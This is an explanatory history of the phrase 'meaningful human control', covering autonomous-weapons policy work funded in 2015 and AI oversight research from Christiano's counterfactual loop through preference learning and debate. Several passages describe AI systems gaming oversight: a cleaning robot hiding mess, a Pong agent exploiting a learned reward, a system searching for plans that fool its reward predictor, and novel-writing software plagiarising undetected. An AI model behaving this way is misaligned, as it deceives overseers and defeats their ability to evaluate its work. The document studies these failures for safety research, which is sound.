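In this letter the phrase helps define what a ban would cover, but the sentence is ambiguous. It may mean that all offensive autonomous weapons are beyond meaningful human control and that governments should ban them all, or that governments should ban only those that are beyond such control. The broad reading would outlaw the munition fired into the checked field, because it selects and engages its target without human intervention. The narrow reading might permit it, because the commander knew what was in the field. The word "offensive" presumably excludes systems that shoot down incoming rockets, but that exclusion is hard to apply to a drone that can guard a base one day and attack one the next.

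In January, Russell and Tegmark had asked how to define meaningful human control and whether governments could enforce a ban. The July letter called for the ban while both questions were still open. The two positions are consistent, because signing a call for research means agreeing only that a question deserves study. People who expected autonomous weapons to spare more civilians than soldiers do could have signed in January, as could people who wanted to outlaw the weapons. Russell and colleagues evidently felt that people had missed this point, since the published agenda "vigorously" disputes the label "anti-AI".

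Signing a call for a ban means endorsing a particular policy, which only governments can carry out. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the July letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". The lack of a definition also matters more in a ban than in a research agenda, where an undefined phrase is one of the things to study. Diplomats can define the phrase after it enters a treaty, as Article 36 hoped they would, but until they do, a government can claim that any weapon it wants to keep is under meaningful human control.

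### The grants round

The institute chose which research projects to fund after the first letter and before the second. Musk pledged $10 million after the Puerto Rico conference, and the institute invited proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute selected 37 to share about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The institute kept back $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas later looked most promising.

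The institute had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's donation in this round. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, thought the good proposals needed more than that and added $1,186,000. This also solved an accounting problem. The institute had to spend Musk's money in three equal yearly parts of $2 million, which would have been hard to do if it funded any project lasting only one or two years.

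According to Open Philanthropy, the round had two stages of proposals. AI experts helped review the first, and a panel made the final choices in late June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the first-round applications. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result, but there were fewer very strong proposals than the institute's early estimate had implied, and deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The institute had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have helped drive away some strong applicants. The budget and hurried timetable also shaped the list of projects, so it is an imperfect guide to what AI researchers wanted to study in 2015.

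The phrase appears in two of the 37 project summaries, Roff's on weapons policy and one by the researcher Paul Christiano on machine learning. Open Philanthropy grouped them separately, describing Roff's subject as controlling autonomous weapons and listing Christiano's project with Russell's among the attempts to have AI systems learn what people value. Other winners worked on closely related problems without using the phrase. Peter Asaro, whose 2012 article was an early source of the fire-button example, received money to study legal liability for the harm that autonomous systems cause. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, took up the January document's problem of systems that resist correction. In the project summary, Fallenstein called the goal a "corrigible agent".

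## The funded project on weapons: Heather Roff and Article 36

The Future of Life Institute recommended $136,918 for Roff's project, about 2% of the roughly $7 million in the round. Roff and Article 36 promised to answer what human control is and how to make sure that it is meaningful. The institute's summary lists a conceptual framework, a free dataset of weapons with autonomous functions, academic papers, policy briefs, and meetings between computer scientists, roboticists, lawyers and diplomats. Article 36 would take the results to governments. The proposal also included a question for engineers about which rules should guide the design of these weapons "both in software and hardware".

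Roff and Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, delivered most of this within about eighteen months. Their slides, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), list their output. Both had given evidence to expert meetings of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the CCW, and had spoken at an event Canada hosted during the CCW's review conference in December 2016. They had written three policy papers, and Roff had four academic papers at various stages, two of them forthcoming. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) also lists two workshops in Arizona, one of them part of the joint project, and a database on Arizona State University's website. This is a respectable return on $136,918. The project answered the question about software and hardware least fully, because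 it never went much beyond general principles for designers.

### Four elements of control

Roff and Moyes set out the framework in a paper for the CCW's expert meeting in April 2016. They start from Article 36's two premises, that force without any human control is unacceptable and that pressing a "fire" button without understanding isn't control. They then leave weapons aside for a while and ask what gives people more control over any technology. They arrive at four elements, which they offer as working tools without claiming the list is complete. The last column of this table is not from their paper.

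| Element | What Roff and Moyes want | What an engineer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | It behaves as expected within known limits, breaks down gradually instead of catastrophically, and lets operators find out its goals and the reasons for its actions | How often it fails, and how often it does what its operator predicted |
| Accurate information | The user understands the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate | How much of what the user believes about the target area is true |
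| Timely action and intervention | A person starts it while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and there is a way to intervene in time | The age of the information at launch, and the time from a warning to a stop |
| Accountability to a certain standard | Identifiable people answer for what they start, and so do the organisations that produced the system | Very little, beyond whether somebody signed the order |

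So an engineer could measure parts of the first three elements. Roff and Moyes come close to suggesting this when they call predictability and reliability the "primary metrics" for whether a machine still works as intended, but they don't propose a measurement. They warn that good technology can't ensure control by itself, because a user also has to know what the weapon is for and what is around it. They also warn that people can trust other systems too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

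Because some systems act faster than people can, the third element allows intervention by "another system, process, or human", and Roff and Moyes say that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. A weapon that only a second computer can stop could therefore pass the intervention half of a test for human control. Roff and Moyes still require a person to start the weapon, but that might be the only thing a person does. They may have had in mind the defensive systems that shoot down rockets, which few governments would have agreed to give up.

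### Before, during and after the fighting

Roff and Moyes also divide control into three layers by time: before a war (*ante bellum*), during it (*in bello*) and after it (*post bellum*). The layers depend on one another. For example, a commander can't predict what a weapon will do if its designers made it unpredictable.

The layer before war covers design, purchasing and training. Roff and Moyes want scientists to take responsibility for the consequences of their work, and give two precedents. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on governments to renounce nuclear weapons, but weapons research continued. In the 1970s biologists successfully paused their research on recombinant DNA. Their task was easier, since they only had to stop experiments in their own laboratories.

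Roff and Moyes then concede that nobody had yet agreed on what form of human control designers should build in, and that much of the information about current weapons was classified or speculative. They thought it might be unreasonable to expect responsible design until somebody outside the industry demanded meaningful human control. On this view, governments have to agree on a requirement before engineers can know what to build. An AI researcher who read the paper in 2016 looking for a problem to work on would have had to wait for governments to define it.

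The layer during war contains the paper's main legal argument. Armed forces distinguish the strategic level, where leaders set the aims of a war, from the operational level, where commanders plan campaigns, and the tactical level, where units fight. Roff and Moyes argue that control must exist at the tactical level, whatever happens above it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
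2. The duty therefore falls on people, and they have to carry it out attack by attack.
3. Attacks take place at the tactical level, so this is the lowest level at which the law needs a person's judgement.
4. A general's approval of a whole campaign can't replace that judgement, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to and judges the new attack.

The argument depends heavily on the word "attack", whose limits the law leaves open. Roff and Moyes want a requirement of meaningful human control to stop governments from stretching the word, but the requirement itself depends on what counts as an attack. A government could declare a six-hour sweep of a province to be one attack, and a single judgement at the start would then satisfy the wording. Roff and Moyes could reply that no commander knows enough about a province to make an informed judgement covering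 the next six hours. That reply is good, but it relies on the information element, and they don't say how much information is enough.

The tactical rule is also hard to reconcile with the F-16 mission that Ekelhof later described, in which people at a headquarters judged the attack and the pilot only carried it out. If that headquarters counts as operational, the rule places control at the tactical level, where nobody was exercising much of it. The rule does fit the mission if approving a particular target always counts as tactical, but then "tactical" describes the kind of decision and does little to identify who makes it.

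The third layer is about whom to blame. Some lawyers thought a commander whose autonomous weapon committed a war crime could at most have been reckless, and Roff and Moyes note that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in hostilities. Others expected an "accountability gap" in which nobody could be held adequately accountable for the harm. Roff had suggested comparing such weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to detect divers and find mines. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and perhaps the commander of an autonomous weapon could be too.

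Roff and Moyes thought most of the difficulty came from treating the weapon as a kind of legal agent. If it is a tool, and governments accept a requirement of meaningful human control, whoever controls the attack is responsible for it. Military law already works a little like this, because commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" of those subordinates. A commander who released a weapon without enough control would presumably have broken the new requirement. That charge is simpler than any of the others, but the court would still have to know how much control was enough.

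Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the decision about where to draw the line "will be political, rather than purely technical", and that governments will prefer different lines because their interests differ. There may still be a technical problem. Speed limits are political too, but a police officer can measure a car's speed without settling what the limit should be. The framework lists factors that raise or lower human control but gives no way to measure it.

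The paper reached its audience while the phrase "meaningful human control" was popular. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, reported that speakers referred to meaningful human control throughout the April meeting and that the United States again preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". Delegates had been using both phrases for two years by then, so their use at the meeting is weak evidence of the paper's influence.

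### Judging a Harpy by the four elements

According to Kumar, delegates in Geneva typically mentioned only two or three deployed weapons that seemed to be autonomous, including the Israeli Harpy drone. Crews launch the Harpy from a ground vehicle behind the battle zone. It circles for hours, searching for radar signals, and attacks a radar when it finds one.

Suppose a commander launches a Harpy at noon to search 400 square kilometres for up to six hours. The commander's staff have located nine of the ten radars in the area. The tenth, which they don't know about, guides civilian ships into a harbour. The numbers are invented.

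The Harpy does fairly well on the first element. Suppose it strikes the radar it has detected in 95 of 100 trials on a test range. The commander can predict that it will hit a radar, but not which one or when. Roff and Moyes say that predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, so the 95% only partly measures it. They give no figure for either factor.

At noon, the commander understands the aim and the weapon, and knows where 90% of the radars are. By five o'clock, several mobile radars have moved, perhaps next to houses, and the harbour radar is still missing from the map. Under the framework, it would be better to know 99% of the locations or to limit the search to one hour, but the framework doesn't specify whether either change would be enough.

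The commander started the weapon while the information was fresh, which seems to satisfy the first half of the third element. As for intervention, suppose nobody can call the drone back but a timer ends its search. The timer is arguably a "process" that intervenes. A two-hour limit would be better than a six-hour one, and ten minutes would be better still, but no particular limit marks the point where control becomes meaningful.

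Accountability is the easiest element to satisfy formally. The commander signed the order, so investigators know whom to question if the drone destroys the harbour radar. The element's name refers to a "certain standard", which Roff and Moyes leave for others to set. That standard would determine whether investigators should punish a commander who knew about nine radars out of ten.

The tactical rule doesn't settle the matter either. A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so it can't move on to a second attack. But armed forces can launch several at once to suppress radars across a wide area. If the commander launches ten, it is unclear whether that is one attack with ten uses of force or ten attacks that each need a separate judgement. Roff and Moyes noted that autonomous weapons might strike widely scattered objects of the same type, and listed this as an open question. Two conscientious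 officers could go through the whole framework, agree on every fact about this launch, and still disagree about whether to allow it, although they would agree on how to improve it.

### A database of 284 weapons

The Red Cross committee had asked for better data on the weapons that armed forces already used, and Roff compiled it from public sources. The database covers deployed weapons from the largest manufacturers in the five leading arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. These countries accounted for about 73% of the world's arms exports, according to the slides. Kumar put the total at 284 systems in September 2016, but the figure in the January 2017 slides is 256 "to date". Neither source has an explanation for the difference.

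Roff coded each weapon on about 20 variables. Most are simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the weapon can navigate, home in on a target, or rank several targets by priority. She then combined most of the main variables into three indices:

- *Self-mobility* covers moving, navigating, homing and persistence.
- *Self-direction* is mainly about targets: identifying them, telling them apart in images, ranking them and acquiring them.
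- *Self-determination* covers deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals, changing those goals, and learning.

A weapon's score on each index is the sum of the weights of the capacities it has, divided by the total weight of all the capacities in that index, so the highest possible score is 1.0. With equal weights, which Roff didn't necessarily use, a missile that can move, navigate and home but can't persist would score 0.75 for self-mobility.

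Kumar reported that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any were capable of self-determination. Roff saw the trend more in communications and target identification than in hardware, and expected armed forces to give newer weapons "more things and vaguer tasks". Homing, the earliest of the targeting technologies, was also the most common feature, according to The Fiscal Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence Gaining the Upper Hand in the US Military?*. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* quotes Roff warning against trusting homing too far. The Buk missile launcher is good at finding aircraft but less good at telling an airliner from a large transport. In 2014, somebody in eastern Ukraine used one to shoot down the airliner MH17, possibly after mistaking it for a military transport.

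A weapon can score low on self-determination and still attack without human approval. Deciding to engage is the capacity that worries campaigners most, but it is only one of five in that index. With equal weights, a weapon that had this capacity and none of the other four would score just 0.2.

Roff also concluded, more boldly, that armed forces fielded weapons with autonomous capacities to replace people rather than work with them. The Pentagon, by contrast, was promoting "centaur warfighting", in which people and machines fight as a team. Roff's conclusion may well be right for some kinds of weapon, especially drones, but a yes-or-no list of capacities can't establish it because the list doesn't record what the operators do.

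The database's main weakness as a study of human control is that the fifteen key variables on the slides mostly describe the weapon. None of them records how large an area commanders let it search, for how long, or what they knew about the place beforehand. Anduril's Altius drone would get the same scores whether or not an operator made the final decision. When Article 36 announced the grant in *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, it said the dataset would help to examine how people maintain control over autonomous functions. Roff's indices are useful for comparing the autonomy of weapons, but none corresponds to the four elements of control, so the project's two main products are largely separate.

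### The December 2016 paper and weapons that learn

Roff wrote a second briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment? The Necessary Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, for the CCW's review conference in December 2016. It drew on the joint project, but the Canadian defence department supported the work, as Roff recalled in *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 retrospective from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

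According to Article 36, Roff argued that if the law requires people to make the decisions about distinction, proportionality and precaution, armed forces can use autonomous weapons only within serious limits. Roff considered weapons that can learn unacceptable, because a commander would have great difficulty knowing their likely effects.

Roff's argument about commanders' knowledge is much stronger against a weapon that keeps learning in the field than against one that stops learning before release. If the weapon keeps learning, the commander is using software that has changed since engineers tested it. If engineers train the weapon on thousands of pictures of tanks and then freeze its software, the commander faces a more ordinary problem. The frozen software may still make odd mistakes, but testers can look for them and count them, much as they could for a weapon that nobody had trained.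 Either way, the position was demanding, because Roff had concluded from the database that future weapons would need to adapt and learn while deployed.

Roff also argued in the paper that the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" amounts to the same thing as "meaningful human control" once one looks at what the law requires. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war says that distinction and proportionality bind persons, not weapons, and Article 36 starts from the same premise. Roff added two terms from American military doctrine. *Positive control* assures that people carry out authorised orders, and *negative control* prevents unauthorised use. Together, these terms make the question one of who has the authority to order an attack and which parts of it they may delegate.

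This is a reasonable reading of American doctrine, but Israel, which also liked the word "judgment", thought that designing and testing a weapon already involved enough of it. The two phrases are equivalent only for governments that accept Roff's account of the law, and those governments probably had the least to disagree about.

### Roff's retrospective

By 2024 Roff had moved on to other work, including advising on the Pentagon's five principles for AI ethics. Austria had just held a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, with participants from more than 140 countries, and meaningful human control was still the preferred term there. Roff thought that diplomats, academics and campaigners had misunderstood it for a decade.

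In Roff's view, meaningful human control means the processes and rules by which people govern the conduct of war, not physical control of a weapon. It has never required someone to pull the trigger for every shot, and nobody has ever had complete physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether it was a sling, a longbow or a nuclear missile. People who insist on physical control can end up preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon that would do less harm, because "there was a human somewhere". Roff also separated meaningful human control from governments' legal reviews of new weapons. These reviews assess whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully, and Roff regarded control as a wider set of considerations.

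The fire-button example supports part of this, since the person at the button physically controls every shot but has no other control. But if control consists of processes, it becomes easy to claim. Roff observed that no state had publicly refused to uphold a process of responsible development and use. If every government can accept the requirement without changing anything, it doesn't separate good practice from bad until somebody specifies which processes count and how to tell whether they work.

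Roff also wrote that Moyes had privately called the phrase a "political concept" for getting governments to negotiate a ban. This is her recollection, but it fits what Article 36 had said publicly about leaving the definition to governments. She complained of "sliding goal posts" because people kept changing what control had to include, and wrote that she had "not seen much clarity on any issues result". She thought technical standards for autonomous systems would still need negotiation because the science of assuring such systems was young. Her assessment is discouraging because her grant was meant to produce answers and she had no obvious reason to understate the progress.

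### The grants to Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach

In the 2015 round, only the project summaries from Roff and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, mention weapons. Peter Asaro's does not, although he had helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

Asaro received $116,974 to study who should be liable when autonomous systems, such as shopping assistants and self-driving cars, cause harm. Asaro's 2016 symposium paper, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, set out the general problem. The slides in Asaro (2017), *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, attribute part of it to a separation of causal, legal and moral agency. A self-driving car, for instance, can cause a death but can't be guilty of anything. The project's planned outputs also included a book-length publication.

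Asaro did discuss weapons when presenting the work, as Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*. A car company can accept strict liability, which means paying for accidents whether or not it was at fault, and the threat of lawsuits then pushes it to make safer cars. In war this mostly fails. An army can sue its supplier over a faulty weapon, but people wrongly hit by the weapon have "no real legal recourse". Asaro also thought that commanders feel less responsible for a weapon as it becomes less predictable, and proposed that they demonstrate, before using a system in war, that they can fully control it. Because a commander can fail such a demonstration, it is closer to an experiment than most of what Roff and Moyes suggested, although Asaro would still have had to say what the commander must do to pass. Asaro's first choice was to prohibit machines from deciding on lethal force.

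Wallach's grant was larger, at $180,000, and paid for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. In February 2016, after the grant had been awarded, he publicly recommended a presidential order declaring that lethal autonomous weapons violate the law of war, according to *Tomorrow's smart machines* (2016). But the workshops were meant to introduce researchers in AI, engineering, law and ethics who were working on similar problems without knowing it.

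AI safety researchers did take part. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman chaired the series with Wallach and the lawyer Gary Marchant. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the project's draft final report by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, lists participants including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, Andrew Critch and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, and Daniel Dewey, who had helped to write the January 2015 research agenda. People who knew about weapons also came, including Anja Kaspersen, who attended all three workshops and worked for the Red Cross committee and then the UN's disarmament office during the series.

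The first workshop, in April 2016, was mostly for introductions. The second, that October, concentrated on how to give AI systems human values. Davey (2016) reported in *Silo Busting in AI Research* that some participants thought the problem would soon be solved, while others doubted that anyone could solve it. It seemed to Wallach that philosophers and social scientists overstated the difficulties and computer scientists understated them.

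Wallach and colleagues ended by recommending an international congress on AI governance by November 2019, funding for interdisciplinary training and research, and detailed studies of AI in particular sectors of the economy, beginning with health care. They said the project's main product was the growth of a community around AI safety and ethics, but admitted that the workshops' contribution to that growth was impossible to measure.

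None of the recommendations is about weapons. The participants had agreed to set the subject aside, along with unemployment and specifically legal questions, because other groups were giving it more serious attention and it would distract from problems they could make progress on. This was a sensible division of labour, since the Geneva talks were already under way. But it also meant that control over weapons was not on the agenda when Soares, Orseau and Russell met with experts on disarmament, at a meeting paid for by the same grants programme that had funded Roff.

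## The funded project on machine learning: Paul Christiano's counterfactual oversight

The same round of grants paid for a much smaller project that also started from "meaningful human control". The institute recommended $50,000 for Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, to study what he called counterfactual human oversight. While Roff and Article 36 wanted people to keep making the decisions about force, Christiano expected that people would soon be unable to make every decision a capable AI system faced, so he looked for a substitute for direct human decisions.

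The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) has the same wording as the original proposal, in which Christiano wrote that meaningful human control can ensure that each decision reflects what a human operator wants, with AI systems supplying only capabilities and advice. He objected that such control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI becomes more capable, presumably because a person's time stays costly while the machine gets faster. But a system that pursues a goal with no oversight is dangerous if the goal is wrong or incomplete. As a middle option, Christiano proposed a system that does what the operator would have told it to do if anyone had asked.

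### A person in the counterfactual loop

Christiano explained the mechanism in a blog essay that survives on an explanatory website as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. It adds a fourth arrangement to the usual three of a person in, on or out of the loop. It works like this:

1. When the system needs a person's view of something it might do, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads very rarely, say 0.001% of the time.
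2. If the coin comes up heads, the system sends the decision and its context to a person, who can take minutes or hours over the answer.
3. Whichever way the coin falls, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.
4. The person's real answers give the predictor something to learn from, and it covers all the decisions that nobody sees.

The system doesn't have to wait for an answer when it consults someone. The answer can arrive long after the decision, so the person isn't necessarily approving anything. The system consults people to give the predictor a real event to forecast, and this works only if the predictor cannot predict how the coin will land.

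Christiano gave two reasons for not cutting the consultations to zero. First, an overseer who steps in once a century may forget what the job is, though he thought this a weak constraint, since one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day. Second, the predictor needs examples, but it needs fewer if it already understands people well. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without first seeing any boxes dropped. A weaker system might need to consult its overseer regularly.

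The delay also gives the overseer time to think carefully, since nothing is held up waiting for the answer, and it allows the overseer to be a group. Christiano even imagined a "democracy-in-the-loop", though he acknowledged a few practical issues.

### Ten bad decisions a day

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 decisions a day about whether to let unusual payments through. If a person needs one minute to review each decision, reviewing them all takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the software refers a random 1% to a person, the review takes 1.7 hours. The predictor handles the other 9,900, and if it wrongly passes 0.1% of them, about ten bad decisions go through every day.

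Whether ten is a lot depends partly on whether the mistakes can be reversed, since a bank can refund a fraudulent payment but an army can't undo a strike on a bus. It also depends on how many the 21 reviewers would have missed. If they got tired and wrongly passed 0.2% of the decisions, full human review would let twenty through. The bank could also use some of the time it saves to review the sampled decisions more carefully. At ten minutes each, the 100 decisions would take about 17 hours, a tenth of the original workload.

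The sample is a poor way to discover rare errors, though. With an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer's 100 daily decisions would include a bad one about once in ten days, so it would take months to tell with much confidence whether the rate was 0.1% or 0.2%. If the bank sent only 0.001% of decisions to a person, which is Christiano's figure, the person would be consulted about once in ten days and would see a bad decision roughly once in 27 years. Reviewing so few decisions makes sense only if many similar systems share what they learn, or if the predictor already understands people very well.

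Christiano names two problems in his summary. The first, which these ten decisions illustrate, is that the system may do harm by wrongly predicting the operator. The second is that the operator has to provide meaningful oversight in areas "too complex for them to reason about unaided". The bank would face this second problem if a reviewer with an hour to spare still couldn't tell a fraud from a complicated but honest transaction. Even a perfect predictor could then still pass the fraud, because the reviewer would have passed it, and sampling more decisions wouldn't help.

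Christiano was aware of this. According to the essay on Arbital, any failure of a system with a strong predictor comes either from the predictor or from something that would have gone wrong under human oversight anyway. That seems right, but most failures could be of the second kind.

The 0.1% figure also assumes that the software runs into the predictor's mistakes by chance. A system that searches for whatever plan will win the most approval runs into them much more often. Suppose it considers 100 tempting but bad plans for each decision, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of fooling the predictor. At least one bad plan will fool the predictor in about 9.5% of decisions, or 950 a day. An error rate measured on ordinary decisions may therefore be far too low for a system that optimises against the predictor. This problem recurs in almost every later experiment.

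### Would it do for weapons?

Christiano's essay mentions "making war" in its first sentence and includes a short digression on autonomous weapons. He suggested a test in which researchers would record the circumstances of a decision, let people deliberate about it at length afterwards, and compare how well an AI system and a human had each predicted the result. He thought that if the AI did better, the objection to automated decisions would become substantially weaker, and a person in the counterfactual loop would be "a legitimate response" to the most common human rights concerns about autonomous weapons.

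This is a more definite experiment than anything Article 36 or Roff proposed. A panel of officers and lawyers could spend a day on each of 200 recorded scenes from a test range, and researchers could count how often the operator's quick decision and the software's prediction each matched the panel's verdict. The software would have done better if it matched 180 verdicts and the operator matched 160.

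Article 36 would not have accepted the result, because it wanted a person to judge each attack, however well the software performed. Nobody considers the particular attack when the person at the fire button acts without judging, and nobody does in the counterfactual loop either, because the weapon acts on a judgement that the person never made.

Christiano was more worried that autonomous weapons might "radically reduce the expense and risk of ending human lives". A better predictor does not address this danger, and might increase it by making the weapons more acceptable.

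### How the idea reached "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano wrote with five other researchers, three of them at Google Brain, became a standard reference in the field. It covers only accidents and describes five research problems, one of which is called scalable oversight. This problem arises when designers know the right objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but it is impractical to do so often. The system then has to extrapolate from a few evaluations and may do so badly.

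Their example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from visible dirt alone may hide the mess under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues turned this into a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and scores its attempts with a number called the reward. In their version, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system receives its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers judge it on all of them. The obvious baseline is to ignore the unscored attempts and learn slowly from the rest. A better method would learn to predict the reward from clues that are easier to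 obtain. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to the detailed evaluation, and later that visible dirt is a rougher guide but even easier to check. It would also have to learn when each clue stops being reliable.

They suggested starting with very simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and showing the system its reward on a random 10% of attempts. The experiment would test whether the system learned nearly as quickly as one that was always shown the reward. This setup meets the four-part test, except that a computer program would stand in for the overseer in the first trials.

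As with Christiano's coin, a random sample gets a demanding evaluation and a learned substitute covers the rest. But the coin was for decisions that a working system makes in the world, while the 2016 problem is mainly about training. The section on scalable oversight also doesn't mention meaningful human control, although Christiano had begun his grant proposal with that idea a year earlier.

Amodei and colleagues state in their acknowledgements that the institute's grants programme supported Christiano, who did a minority of his work as a contractor for another organisation and at OpenAI. They also note that their discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of the authors, which appeared on Christiano's blog. Christiano writes in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* that the same programme had supported the blog, whose index includes the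 essay on the counterfactual loop.

Documents connect the institute's money to the blog, and the blog to part of the 2016 paper. Scalable oversight might still have existed without the grant, since other researchers had already trained robots on direct human feedback by 2014, and six people wrote the paper.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out eight research topics and credited Christiano with strongly influencing two of them. One, robust human imitation, was how to train a system to do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think, which is close to the counterfactual loop without the coin. The other, informed oversight, was how to help an overseer assess a system's work accurately.

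Taylor and colleagues illustrated informed oversight with software that writes novels. Even software less intelligent than its human overseer could plagiarise undetected, because copying a book and disguising the copy is easier than finding the original. They discussed Christiano's suggestion that the system produce a report with its work, in this case a list of the books it had borrowed from. But they couldn't say what such a report should contain in general, when the overseer doesn't know which kinds of cheating to look for.

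They also separated informed oversight from scalable oversight. Scalable oversight, as they understood it, deals with feedback that takes too many resources to provide, while informed oversight deals with systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, even if feedback takes few resources. Researchers were beginning to name and write about the two problems in Christiano's short proposal separately.

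### Learning from 700 comparisons

A year later Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) that a learned substitute for human judgement could work. They trained systems to control simulated robots and play video games without giving them the score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to predict these choices, and the system practised to maximise the predicted reward. All three processes ran at the same time, so the person kept seeing new behaviour.

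The predictor gives every moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the two clips have equal totals, the chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first clip is ahead by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it is ahead by three, about 95%. Training adjusts the numbers until these chances fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

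Christiano and his coauthors trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually a little less effective than computer-generated feedback, which nearly matched training on the true reward |
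| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but failure to pass the first level of *Qbert* |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright, after less than an hour of feedback |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Success after less than an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Success for much of the game, with some confusion when the background changed |

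People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and an experiment with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Christiano had called human control increasingly expensive in 2015, but two years later, at least for video games, it cost about as much as the computing.

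Both problems from his proposal appeared in the experiments. The predictor went wrong in tests where a computer replaced the human judges and gave all its feedback at the start. In *Pong*, a system trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips had taught the predictor only part of what winning involves, and the system optimised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback during training. *Qbert* was a mild case of work too complex to judge. Short clips of the game can be confusing, and a person who can't tell which clip is better can't teach the predictor anything useful, however many clips they watch.

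The paper's acknowledgements thank OpenAI and DeepMind but don't mention the institute's grant. Its only links to the 2015 project are therefore Christiano and a similar idea, which aren't enough to count the paper as a result of the $50,000.

The institute continued to fund this line of work. Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* records that it recommended $225,000 for Owain Evans at Oxford, for a project with "safely scalable" AI in its title that would build on a later proposal of Christiano's. In that proposal, a person supervises a new system with the help of earlier versions of it, which together make a slow but more capable overseer. This was an attempt to solve the second problem, since the person no longer has to reason unaided.

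### Scalable oversight in 2026

The meaning of scalable oversight has shifted since 2016, when Amodei and colleagues were mostly concerned with evaluations that cost too much. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than people. Most recent experiments address this harder version, and many use *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right, in the hope that it is easier to point out a lie than to defend one.

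*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical answer, though only for idealised debates, to the question of how much of a debate a judge has to read. In one scheme, Alice writes out every step of a long computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that step. For a computation of *s* steps, each combining two earlier results, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, so doubling the number of steps adds one bit. With about a million steps, the limit is 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it.

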